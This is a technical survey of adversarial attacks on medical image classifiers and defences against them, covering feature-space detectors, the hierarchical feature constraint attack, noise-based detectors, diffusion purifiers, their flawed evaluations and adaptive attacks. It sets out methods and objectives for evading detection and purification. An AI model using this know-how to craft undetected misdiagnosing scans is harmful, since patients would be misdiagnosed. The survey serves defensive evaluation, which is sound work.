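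Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, built a similar attack that changes only the pixels inside the lesion, in photographs of skin and retina. The heat maps still moved away from the lesion, so a perturbation doesn't have to spread across the image to have this effect. But the experiment doesn't settle Ma's prediction, because the shift is partly by design (the attack's objective rewards changes to the heat map) and Li and colleagues didn't test any detector.

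The two explanations are compatible, since a perturbation outside the lesion could move the features that far. Ma and colleagues suggest that the features are so easy to move because developers often train large networks designed for photographs on much simpler medical tasks, and the loss then rises very steeply around each medical image.

More recent work shows that medical classifiers use patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) altered each training image so that a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a specialist, the new dataset would look like ordinary images with random labels. A second classifier trained on it still reached 81.6% balanced accuracy on unaltered pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% on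 nine types of tissue image, where guessing gives 11%. It could only have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added.

Adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from relying on these patterns, lowered balanced accuracy on the tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%. Mouton and colleagues used images 32 pixels across and did not compare them with photographs, so their study helps explain why the features of medical images move, but not why they move further than those of photographs.

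### An attack that keeps the features normal

If features are easy to push out of the normal range, they should also be easy to push back into it. Yao and colleagues built an attack on this idea, which they call the hierarchical feature constraint. It adds a second term to the objective of any standard attack:

J = J_attack + Σ (λₗ/2) (fₗ(x) − μₗ)ᵀ Cₗ⁻¹ (fₗ(x) − μₗ), summed over all layers l

The vector fₗ(x) holds the image's features in layer l, and μₗ and Cₗ are the mean and covariance of normal features from the target class, or from the cluster within that class that best fits the image. The constant λₗ sets the weight of layer l. The added term is a sum of squared Mahalanobis distances, so the attacker wants both a wrong diagnosis and features that, in every layer, are typical of real patients with that diagnosis.

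In the two-feature example, the attack can stop at (1, 1) instead of going on to (3, 2). The classifier still outputs "pneumonia" because the score, 3 + 2 = 5, is above 4, although its confidence is only 73%. The squared distance is 1²/1 + 1²/4 = 1.25, so the image passes the detector.

Earlier attacks had tried to copy the features of one real image. Yao and colleagues argue that this is difficult in medicine, where backgrounds and lesions differ so much that an attacker can't match another patient's scan in every layer within a small budget. Matching a whole population of scans is less demanding. Their measurements support this. On chest X-rays, an attack that copied the nearest real image fooled the classifier only 53.1% of the time and left the Mahalanobis detector with an AUC of 38.3%. With the feature constraint, the figures were 95.8% and zero. (For the retinal images, the published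 results for the nearest-image attack match another attack's chest X-ray results in all five detector columns, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

The main experiment tested the attack against several detectors at once. The classifiers were a ResNet-50 for retinal images and chest X-rays, and a ResNet-18 for brain CT. The table shows the results for PGD with a budget of 1/256, first without and then with the added term. TPR is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10%. The support vector machine and neural network detectors were trained on labelled attacks.

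| Detector | Retina: AUC | Retina: TPR | Chest X-ray: AUC | Chest X-ray: TPR | Brain CT: AUC | Brain CT: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100 → 4.2 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Kernel density | 99.4 → 73.4 | 98.6 → 13.2 | 100 → 82.3 | 100 → 50.5 | 100 → 61.5 | 100 → 23.1 |
| LID | 99.6 → 73.2 | 98.6 → 35.5 | 100 → 49.1 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 49.3 | 100 → 23.1 |
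| Support vector machine | 99.8 → 23.1 | 99.5 → 0 | 100 → 5.8 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 75.5 | 100 → 51.5 |
| Neural network | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 8.2 | 100 → 33.7 | 100 → 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9 → 35.9 | 9.1 → 0 | 49.2 → 26.2 | 22.7 → 0 | 100 → 43.7 | 100 → 1.5 |

The attack with the added term still changed the diagnosis in 99.5% of retinal images, 90.9% of chest X-rays and all brain scans.

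The true-positive rates show the damage better than the AUCs. On retinal images, kernel density kept an AUC of 73.4% but caught only 13.2% of the attacks at a 10% false-positive rate, where flagging images at random would catch 10%. The best remaining detectors were kernel density on chest X-rays and the support vector machine on brain CT, which each caught about half of the attacks.

Even these may not be dependable. When the starting attack was BIM, which is closely related to PGD, kernel density caught only 6.8% of the attacks on chest X-rays. The test sets were also small, with roughly 220 retinal images, 320 chest X-rays and 75 brain scans, judging from the group's description of its data split. Differences of a few points mean little in sets this small, but a fall from 100% to zero is too large to be due to chance.

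The results also bear on Ma's explanation. The features looked normal even though the feature constraint doesn't confine the perturbation to the lesion. An attacker can evidently compensate for whatever part the spread of a perturbation plays in making standard attacks detectable.

A larger perturbation helps the attacker when the attack also constrains the features. Joel and colleagues found that larger perturbations were easier to detect, and the extended paper confirms this for standard attacks. On CIFAR-10, doubling the budget from 8/256 to 16/256 raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC against BIM from 91.4% to 99.0%. With the feature constraint, the same change lowered the AUC from 82.7% to 76.4%, because the extra budget gave the attack more room to correct the features. The features that were easiest to push out of range were also the easiest to bring back, and chest X-rays were much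 easier to disguise than photographs. On the X-rays, a budget of 1/256 was enough to bring the AUC to zero.

### What this attacker had to know

In the main experiment, the attacker had the classifier's parameters and a set of training images from which to learn what normal features look like, but did not know which detector was in use. A single objective weakened all six detectors, so keeping the choice secret would not have helped much.

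An attacker who knows the detector can evade it even more effectively. An attack aimed only at the kernel density detector reduced its AUC on retinal images to 51.6%, further than the feature constraint did. But the neural network detector still had an AUC of 95.0% against this attack.

The attacker doesn't need a precise model of normal features. Describing each layer with a single cluster worked nearly as well as using 64. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reports something similar for photographs, with a different kind of example, in which the image changes a great deal but the classifier's answer stays the same. The penalty on feature distance that defeated the Mahalanobis detector also defeated a second one fitted on separate data. The attacker needed to know that a feature-distance detector was in use, but not its parameters.

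Yao's group also tested the attack without access to the classifier's parameters. The attacker trained a substitute with the same architecture and training data, and had a larger perturbation budget of 4/256. On retinal images with a ResNet-50, adding the feature constraint to BIM cut the Mahalanobis AUC from 100% to 9.1%, but it also cut the share of images that fooled the classifier from 83.2% to 68.2%. The attack was much less successful on chest X-rays with the same network, where the Mahalanobis AUC fell only from 95.4% to 85.9% and the kernel density AUC from 92.6% to 89.4%. The group states that the attack gets past most detectors in this setting, but this overstates the result for that case, and keeping the model's parameters secret may offer some protection. With VGG16 on the same X-rays, however, the Mahalanobis AUC fell from 89.2% to 8.6%.

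### Attacks that look too normal

An AUC of 4.2% is far worse than guessing, which would score 50%. It means that in 95.8% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the detector rated the attacked image as less suspicious. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* attributes this to the attack's ability to pull an image's features closer to the average than those of clean images.

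A defender could reverse the detector so that it flags the lowest scores, which would turn an AUC of 4.2% into 95.8% and the zeros for chest X-rays and brain CT into 100%. A two-sided test, which rejects images that score too high or too low, would be more practical because it would also catch standard attacks. Neither of the group's papers reports such a test.

An unusually low score is more informative with many features than with two. If clean features follow a normal distribution, about 46% of clean images in the two-feature example score below 1.25, so the attack at (1, 1) does not stand out. With the 1,024 features of Li and Zhu's detector, squared distances would average 1,024, and 95% of clean images would fall between about 937 and 1,115. Real patients all differ from the average in some respects, and these small differences add up to a fairly predictable total. An image with a score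 of 600 would be suspicious because its features, taken together, would be too close to average.

A two-sided test would not fix every detector. Kernel density and LID had AUCs between 49% and 82% against the hidden PGD attacks, so they did not consistently score those attacks as more typical than real images, and reversing the scores would help little or not at all.

An attacker could also aim for an average score instead of the lowest possible one. Nobody appears to have tested this on medical images, so what follows is only reasoning. The attacker would penalise features for being either closer to the average than usual or farther from it. This looks easier than what Yao and colleagues did. A standard attack leaves the features too far from the average and the feature constraint brings them too close, so some perturbation in between should have an ordinary score. But a detector may check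 many layers, and the features would have to look ordinary in all of them at once while the diagnosis stays wrong.

Two experiments on natural images suggest that an attacker could manage this. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) attacked a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the class scores respond. The attacker recorded how the scores of ordinary images respond to noise and built adversarial examples whose scores responded in the same way. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught fewer than 2.2% of them, and a trained classifier that used the same scores caught fewer than 1.6%. Flagging images at random would have caught 5%, so the adversarial examples looked slightly more normal than ordinary images, but the difference was so small that a two-sided test, which also flags images that look too normal, would have had little to detect.

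*ODDR* (2023) is closer to the case at hand because it uses Mahalanobis distance. It studies adversarial patches, conspicuous areas added to a photograph. Fragments of an ordinary patch had much larger distances than the rest of the image and formed a separate group. When the attacker matched the patch to the average distribution of randomly chosen clean fragments, the two groups merged. In both studies, the attacker aimed for ordinary values and came close to them, though neither study involved a small perturbation of a medical image.

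Combining the distance with another check might help. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector on "garbage" images, made only to minimize the distance. They found that slightly altering the input before computing the distance was very useful for catching these images. However, the images were not slightly perturbed patient scans, and the attacker had not prepared for the alteration.

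A defender could also train on the hidden attacks. The trained detectors in Yao's experiments were fitted only to standard attacks, as were the logistic regressions that the Mahalanobis and LID detectors used to combine scores from different layers. The support vector machine's AUC of 5.8% on chest X-rays suggests that its boundary put the hidden attacks well on the clean side, and new training examples might correct that. The attacker could then design attacks to evade the retrained detector. Yao's group has proposed a defence called Medical Aegis against such attackers.

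The group's distance term also responds to medical images that are merely unusual. They used it as an anomaly score after pasting artificial lesions of random shape into clean images. The score separated these from untouched images with AUCs between 84.9% and 99.7%, although the lesions changed the classifier's output in at most 10% of cases. They present this as a promising use of the method, and it may well be. But in a detector meant for attacks, most of these alarms would be for images that the classifier had classified correctly, and a second threshold at the low end would add more false alarms.

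## Detectors and purifiers that alter the input

An attack that keeps a classifier's features within normal values can evade a detector that examines only the unaltered image. But the resulting misdiagnosis may depend on a precise arrangement of pixels, so another small change to the image may undo it. Some detectors therefore alter each image, run the classifier again and flag the image if the two predictions differ. Purifiers give the classifier only the altered image.

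### Comparing predictions before and after a change

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi published in 2018, is the best-known test of this kind. (The "features" here are pixels, not numbers inside the network.) The detector makes simplified copies of the image, for example by rounding its grey levels or blending each pixel with its neighbours, and compares the classifier's output on the original with its output on each copy:

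score(x) = max ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁, taken over all simplifications s

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If smoothing an X-ray lowers its probability of pneumonia from 95% to 30%, both class probabilities change by 0.65 and the score is 1.3. A fall from 95% to 93% gives a score of 0.04. The developer sets the threshold on clean images, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

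Rounding pixel values often leaves part of an attack intact. Reducing 256 grey levels to 32 makes each new level as wide as eight old ones. If an attacker brightens every pixel by one level, about seven pixels in eight round to the same value as before, but the eighth jumps by eight levels, so the average change in brightness stays the same. The perturbation disappears completely only where pixels lie well away from a rounding boundary, as in handwriting scans that are almost entirely black and white. Most of an X-ray is intermediate grey, so some of the perturbation survives.

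Rounding can still spoil an attack that relies on fractions of a grey level. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), about 38% of the adversarial photographs made with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, stopped working after their pixel values were rounded to whole numbers. Ma and colleagues disabled a chest X-ray classifier with a perturbation of 0.3/255. That is less than half a grey level, so saving the image with 256 levels would probably erase it, but hospital systems often store more levels.

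Smoothing and JPEG compression did little to restore a chest X-ray classifier's performance under attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026). The classifier, which covered 15 conditions, had an AUC of 79.9% on clean images and 49.6% under PGD. Smoothing the attacked images raised the AUC to 51.2%, and JPEG compression raised it to 53.3%. Pal and colleagues used these steps to repair the predictions, whereas detection only requires the predictions to change. Even so, an AUC that stays near 50% suggests that few predictions returned to what they were before the attack.

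Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use random noise instead. Their detector has three steps:

1. Record the classifier's output, a probability between 0 and 1 that the patient has the disease.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 (roughly eight grey levels) and record the output again. Repeat this eight times and take the median.
3. Flag the image if the output has moved away from the predicted class by more than two standard deviations of the change that the same noise causes in clean images.

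If the changes in clean images follow a bell curve, this rule should flag about 2.3% of them. The table shows the percentages of attacked and then clean images flagged, averaged over FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. The chest X-rays came from a set of 5,856 images of children, the brain scans from a set of 7,023 and the retinal photographs from a set of 3,200. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, and the other two classifiers are convolutional networks.

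| Classifier | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1 / 2.5 | 97.9 / 2.2 | 93.0 / 4.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 98.1 / 1.8 | 93.7 / 4.4 |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2 / 4.0 | 94.1 / 2.2 | 89.0 / 2.3 |

The true-positive rate averaged 94.8% and the false-positive rate 3.0%. The lowest single true-positive rate was 81.7%, for FGSM attacks on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2.

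These rates count only attacks that changed the diagnosis on images the classifier had originally got right. That is defensible, since a failed attack does no harm. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included failed attacks and originally misclassified images for ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked images. Keeping only images whose original prediction was within 0.2 of the correct label raised this to 98.0%, but excluded 195 of the 624 test images. A hospital can't apply that filter, because it doesn't know the correct label or what the classifier would have predicted without the attack.

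The noise level also seems better tuned than a hospital could count on. The best level ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 depending on the classifier and image type, but was 0.01 for DeepFool, which makes smaller changes than the other attacks. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for choosing the level, and a hospital would have to choose it without knowing which attack to expect.

A more serious problem is that each attack stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. The attacked images were therefore probably close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance is most likely to push them back across it. Suppose an attack stops when the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 55%, and noise then lowers the raw score by 3. The probability falls to 6%, a change that any sensible detection threshold would catch. If the attacker had continued until the probability was 99.9%, the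 same fall in the raw score would leave it at 98.0%, a change of less than two percentage points. Noise might lower the raw score of the stronger attack by more than 3, but an experiment whose attacks stop at the boundary can't show whether it does.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test an attack aimed at their detector, but they list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among its strengths. They argue that an attack that survives noise is hard to make. The standard way to make one is to add random noise while computing the attack and look for changes that work on average. *Are Odds Really Odd?* had already defeated a detector that adds noise to photographs. The 94.8% is therefore best read as a result against attackers who don't know about the noise.

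### Cleaning the image before classification

If a small change can restore the right diagnosis, a defender may prefer to clean every image before classifying it. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen's MagNet (2017) does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoder only on clean images, so that it would reproduce normal content and lose anything else. MagNet acts as a detector by rejecting any image that differs too much from its reconstruction, and as a purifier by passing the reconstructions of the remaining images to the classifier. The difficulty is that an autoencoder accurate enough to preserve a lesion may also preserve the perturbation.

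Later purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known one, DiffPure. It first mixes the suspect image with noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n

Here x is the image, n is Gaussian noise, and aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The diffusion model then works backwards from xₜ, estimating the noise at each step and removing some of it, until a clean-looking image remains for the classifier.

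For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the model's 1,000 noising steps. With the noise schedule from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), aₜ is about 0.90 and the added noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 grey levels, about five times the usual perturbation budget of 8 for these photographs. Nie and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the more noise the purifier adds, the harder it is to tell a noisy adversarial image from a noisy clean one. With enough noise, the model should treat both alike and return a clean image.

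A developer can purify inputs with a diffusion model without retraining the classifier or training the diffusion model on attacks. Nie and colleagues reported that this method achieved robust accuracy up to 36 percentage points higher than adversarial training did against kinds of attack that the training had not covered. Researchers have since applied purification to DNA sequences and built denoisers for medical images. At least one of these denoisers failed against an attacker who knew about it.

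### How much noise a lesion can survive

The noise that a purifier adds to hide an attack also hides other small, faint features. Suppose a lesion is five pixels across and 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, and the purifier adds noise of 40 grey levels. Averaging over the lesion's 25 pixels reduces the noise to 8 levels, so the lesion barely stands out. If an equally bright lesion is 40 pixels across, averaging over its 1,600 pixels reduces the noise to 1 level, and the lesion is still easy to see.

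When the noisy image could have come from more than one original, the diffusion model has to fill in whatever its training images make likely. A model trained mostly on healthy patients would presumably fill in healthy tissue, and one trained mostly on tumours could add a tumour that the patient doesn't have.

Medical purifiers may be able to use less noise than this. An attack on an X-ray often needs to change pixels by only one grey level. Noise of five levels would average out to one level over a small lesion, so the lesion would probably survive purification. But if a purifier is tuned for changes of one level, an attacker can switch to changes of four, which a radiologist might also fail to see.

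Experiments on photographs confirm the trade-off. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that adding more noise steps to DiffPure steadily raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and steadily lowered its accuracy on clean images. In *Divide and Conquer* (2025), Pei, Lyu and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by adding heavy noise where the classifier's attention is strongest and light noise elsewhere. This improved results on photographs, but it looks risky in medicine. On a clean scan, a good classifier focuses most on the lesion, so the lesion would get the heaviest noise.

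Purifiers also change clean images more than the attacks do. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, ran several purifiers on photographs from ImageNet and compared the results with the originals. DiffPure's output typically differed from the original by about 13 grey levels per pixel, more than three times the limit of 4 that is common in ImageNet attacks. The output of their own purifier, trained to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, differed by about 5 grey levels.

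Standard tests of clean accuracy can miss this damage because the test images closely resemble the diffusion model's training images. Chen and Lu argue that a diffusion model pulls an unfamiliar image towards its training data, while the classifier may have learned to handle the difference. They found that diffusion purifiers were particularly sensitive to colour shifts. They tested only photographs, but the medical equivalent might be a scanner or exposure setting absent from the diffusion model's training data.

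Evidence from medicine is limited. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) cites an analysis of DiffPure on the classification of metastatic tissue, but nobody seems to have established how often diffusion purification changes the diagnosis when an image has not been attacked. A useful study would report sensitivity by lesion size, because a purifier could erase the smallest tumours while average accuracy stayed high.

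### Why a purifier can look stronger than it is

The attacks described so far need a gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. A purifier can make the gradient hard to compute without making the classifier safer. Rounding pixel values is the simplest example. A tiny change in a pixel almost always leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack stalls, even though a slightly larger change might still alter the diagnosis.

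Diffusion purifiers cause two difficulties. The first is memory. To get an exact gradient, the attacker has to trace the calculation back through every denoising step, and each step is a pass through a large network. Researchers have used several ways around this:

- BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, runs the purifier normally but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. It often treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged.
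- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. It is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.
- Lee and Kim's surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that the whole calculation fits in memory.
- Checkpointing saves the image at each step and recomputes everything else when needed. It is slow, but it gives the exact gradient.

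Randomness is the other difficulty. The purifier draws new noise on every run, so a change that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next. The usual answer is to average the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT:

g = (1/N) Σ ∇ℓ(h(P(x, nᵢ)), y), summed over i = 1 to N

P(x, nᵢ) is the purified image when the noise is nᵢ, h is the classifier, ℓ is the loss and ∇ is the gradient with respect to x. If the useful part of the gradient has size 1 and randomness adds an error of typical size 5, a single run is nearly useless. Averaging over 20 runs cuts the error to about 1.1, and averaging over 128 cuts it to about 0.4.

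Li and colleagues show how much these choices matter by collecting results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy on clean images in this setting is about 90%. Only the attack differs between rows.

| How the attacker computed the gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4 |
| Nie and colleagues' original evaluation | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim's method | 51.1 |
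| Exact gradient, 20 runs, 200 attack steps | 45.8 |
| Exact gradient, 40 runs, 200 attack steps | 45.6 |
| Exact gradient, 20 runs, 400 attack steps | 46.2 |

Doubling the number of runs or steps made no real difference, which suggests that this attack had reached its limit. A developer who tested only with BPDA would have reported almost twice the purifier's actual robust accuracy.

Even a well-known attack can make a defense look more robust than it is. In Lee and Kim's experiments, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy against AutoAttack, the standard tool for evaluating robustness, but only 46.8% against PGD with averaging.

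### What happened when others repeated the tests

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the existing attack code, even in versions meant to compute exact gradients. Some versions averaged over too few runs. Some called the denoiser at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes because of a rounding discrepancy. Others left out part of the calculation.

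The omission mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the suspect image only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. Without it, the attacker had no meaningful information about how the image affected the result, and MimicDiffusion appeared to have a robust accuracy of 92.7%.

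The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after each re-evaluation, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses the input to guide the denoising, ADP is a related method that predates DiffPure, and DISCO reconstructs images without a diffusion model.

| Purifier | Re-evaluated by | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 74.4 | 46.8 |
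| DiffPure | Kassis and colleagues | 62.1 | 48.1 |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| GDMP | Kassis and colleagues | 24.5 | 19.5 |
| ADP | Lee and Kim | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | Lee and Kim | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| MimicDiffusion | Kassis and colleagues | 92.7 | 25.8 |

The final figure for MimicDiffusion comes from a majority vote over 128 purified copies, while the other figures for diffusion purifiers come from single purifications. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients with averaging and concluded that DiffPure and GDMP perform worse than their designers claimed. Three groups now put DiffPure between 45% and 49% in this kind of test, so that range is probably about right. That is still an improvement, since an ordinary classifier would get almost nothing right under the same attack.

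Kassis and colleagues argue that even this evaluation overstates robustness, because it gives the attacker only one try. A randomized purifier may succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same image, so an attacker who can resubmit the image needs only one failure. When they counted an image as safe only if the classifier was right after all ten purifications, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 17.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 89.1% under the same test.

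How much this applies to a hospital depends on how it receives images. An insurer could notice ten copies of the same mole photograph and block the sender, but a screening service couldn't do this if it keeps no record of past submissions.

The defender can also purify an image several times and take the majority diagnosis. Voting over ten purified copies raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, voting over eight copies raised it from 12.1% to 29.7% for one classifier. However, this requires running a slow purifier many times for every scan.

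Kassis and colleagues then defeated the majority vote with a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. Standard attacks alter each pixel largely independently of its neighbours, and the purifier's noise easily covers the resulting fine patterns. Under a majority vote, the low-frequency attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the attack was limited by a measure of visual similarity rather than a per-pixel budget. But they fit the lesion example. A purifier has to keep broad, smooth variations in brightness because real images are full of them, and an attacker can use the same variations to carry an attack.

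They also offer a theoretical explanation. The denoiser used in diffusion purification is itself a neural network, so an attacker who traces the gradient through it can find inputs that make it produce the wrong image. This undermines the case for purification, which assumes that the denoiser returns normal images whatever its input. The theorem shows that the attack acts on the purifier as well as on the classifier, but not that the attack must succeed. The experiments are better evidence of its success.

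### The designers' replies

Purifier designers have largely accepted the criticism of the early tests and tried to build stronger defenses. Li and colleagues retrain the diffusion model to recover clean originals from noisy adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points over DiffPure, with similar accuracy on clean images. The gain is modest, and the method needs adversarial examples for training, which DiffPure does not.

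Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, add more randomness by drawing new noise at each denoising step instead of continuing from the previous noise. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with the share of new noise, and they report an advantage of more than 20 percentage points over earlier purifiers under a strong attack. Some of that advantage could be real, since the majority-vote results show that randomness gives some protection. But more randomness also makes the gradient harder to estimate, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker attack.

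The most recent reply is *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), which combines several noise levels. A denoiser that starts from heavy noise keeps little of the attack but blurs the details, while one that starts from light noise keeps the details along with some of the attack. TARO makes both estimates and moves the image towards a target:

target = coarse + γ (fine − coarse)

The target is the blurred estimate when γ is 0 and the detailed one when γ is 1. Values above 1 exaggerate the detail. The purifier repeats this many times, adjusting the image slightly each time.

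Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO with several adaptive attacks, including DiffBreak's. They report that under a per-pixel budget it is more robust than earlier diffusion purifiers and keeps high accuracy on clean images. They attacked the purifier and classifier together, averaged over the noise and checked that the gradient passed through the purifier's inner loop, because careless handling of that loop can severely inflate the results. But no independent group seems to have re-tested TARO yet, and MimicDiffusion's 92.7% also looked convincing until another group computed the gradient properly.

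Wesego and Rooshenas found that the best value of γ, which controls the level of detail, depends on the attack. Too much detail reduces robustness when the attacker may change each pixel by a fixed amount, but smoother, more spread-out changes require more detail. They recommend choosing γ on validation images, which a hospital could do only for known attacks. They provide no evidence on whether a subtle fracture or a small nodule is preserved after the repeated adjustments.

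All the robust accuracies in these re-evaluations and replies come from natural images, mostly 32 pixels across. Medical classifiers are easier to fool at small perturbation budgets, but medical images are also much more alike than natural photographs, which might help a diffusion model learn what normal looks like. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so the CIFAR-10 percentages aren't reliable forecasts for X-rays.

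### Attacks made by a diffusion model

Attackers can use diffusion models too. Pal and colleagues add noise to a compressed version of a real chest X-ray and let a diffusion model reconstruct it, guided by a short text prompt made up of "chest X-ray image of", a placeholder and "pathology". The attack adjusts only how the prompt is encoded, leaving the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged, until the reconstructed X-ray fools the classifier. It keeps the successful version closest to the original.

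The attack has no limit on how much each pixel can change, so its changes can be larger than those of a standard attack, but they should look like things that occur in real X-rays. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack cut the AUC of a DenseNet classifier from 79.3% to 38.9%. For 15 conditions at once, it cut the AUC from 83.2% to 48.8%.

Pal and colleagues report that their attack did more damage than FGSM, PGD or CW to all three classifiers they tested, while changing the images less visibly. But in their tests, PGD lowered one atelectasis classifier's AUC only from 75.6% to 74.5%, despite leaving visible patterns in the images. PGD did far more damage to chest X-ray classifiers in Ma and colleagues' experiments, so the standard attacks in the new study were probably well short of full strength, which makes the new attack look better by comparison.

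The clinical check is more informative. A clinician's reading of the X-ray stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the test with 15 conditions. For the other 26.2% in that test, the attack apparently changed what the image showed, at least to this clinician. If so, the classifier may have been right to change its answer, and those images are closer to forgeries than to adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs several radiologists and a measure of how often they agree.

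Pal and colleagues found that smoothing and JPEG compression barely affected the attack. The classifier's AUC on attacked images rose from 44.4% to 45.8% with smoothing and 46.5% with JPEG compression, compared with 79.9% on clean images. Adversarial training with a high proportion of attacked images raised it to 53.6%. They did not test a diffusion purifier.

A purifier would probably do poorly against changes made by a generative model. It moves an image towards what is likely given its training data, and the generative model has learned to produce much the same kind of image. A denoiser can remove a standard perturbation because it is a fine pattern that no X-ray machine produces, but it would probably leave a slightly denser patch of lung, which resembles real anatomy. Adding more noise would eventually erase the patch, but it would also erase a real one of the same size and density.

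Dai and colleagues argue that generated attacks, like ordinary ones, tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so even a small disturbance may restore the right answer. Their purifier blurs the image slightly and then sharpens it with a diffusion model, and they report that it works against both kinds of attack on photographs. The random-noise detector relies on a similar argument and has the same weakness, because an attacker can keep pushing the image further past the boundary. Smoothing also worked poorly on Pal and colleagues' X-rays, which suggests that their attacks were not especially fragile.

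To find out, someone would need to run a diffusion purifier trained on chest X-rays on both the altered images and the originals, then ask radiologists to read all the results. For images where the alteration had changed the clinician's reading, the purifier would succeed only if it restored the patient's original anatomy as well as the classifier's first answer. A purifier has only the altered image to work from, and if the edit is plausible enough, nothing in that image indicates what was there before.

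## Testing detectors against attackers who know about them

Most of the detectors described so far have been tested only against standard attacks. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade a particular detector, are a harder test. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports adaptive attacks that defeated all ten detectors it tested, which came from seven papers.

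### One objective for two goals

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong label t. The usual approach puts both goals into one sum:

minimise ℓ(x′, t) + λ g(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss for the label t, which falls as that label becomes more probable. g is the detector's score, shifted so that any input scoring below zero passes, and λ sets the detector's weight in the sum. Yao and colleagues' hierarchical feature constraint has the same form, with distance from normal features in place of g.

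The weight λ on the detector score is hard to choose. Suppose the search minimizes the loss plus λ times the detector score. One altered X-ray has a loss of 2 and a detector score of −5, so it passes the detector easily but still gets the correct diagnosis. Another has a loss of 0.1 and a detector score of −0.5, so it passes the detector and gets the wrong diagnosis. If λ is 1, the sums are −3 and −0.4, so the search selects the first X-ray, which is useless to the attacker. If λ is 0.1, the sums are 1.5 and 0.05, so the search selects the second.

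Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the first outcome perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its perturbation budget on a test it has already passed. They add that the right weight may change during a single attack. A researcher who chooses the weight badly will see the attack fail and may attribute the failure to the detector.

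One attack tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector without having to weight one goal against the other. At each step it works on only one goal, moving to the detector once the classifier is wrong, and avoids changes that would undo progress on the other. In tests on four previously unbroken detectors, it cut the classifier's accuracy to zero and left the detector with an AUC below 50% in every case. One of these detectors plants decoy patterns in the classifier to make attacks recognisable. Its designers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded. The new attack succeeded every time when the detector flagged 5% of normal images, and 93% of the time when it flagged half of them.

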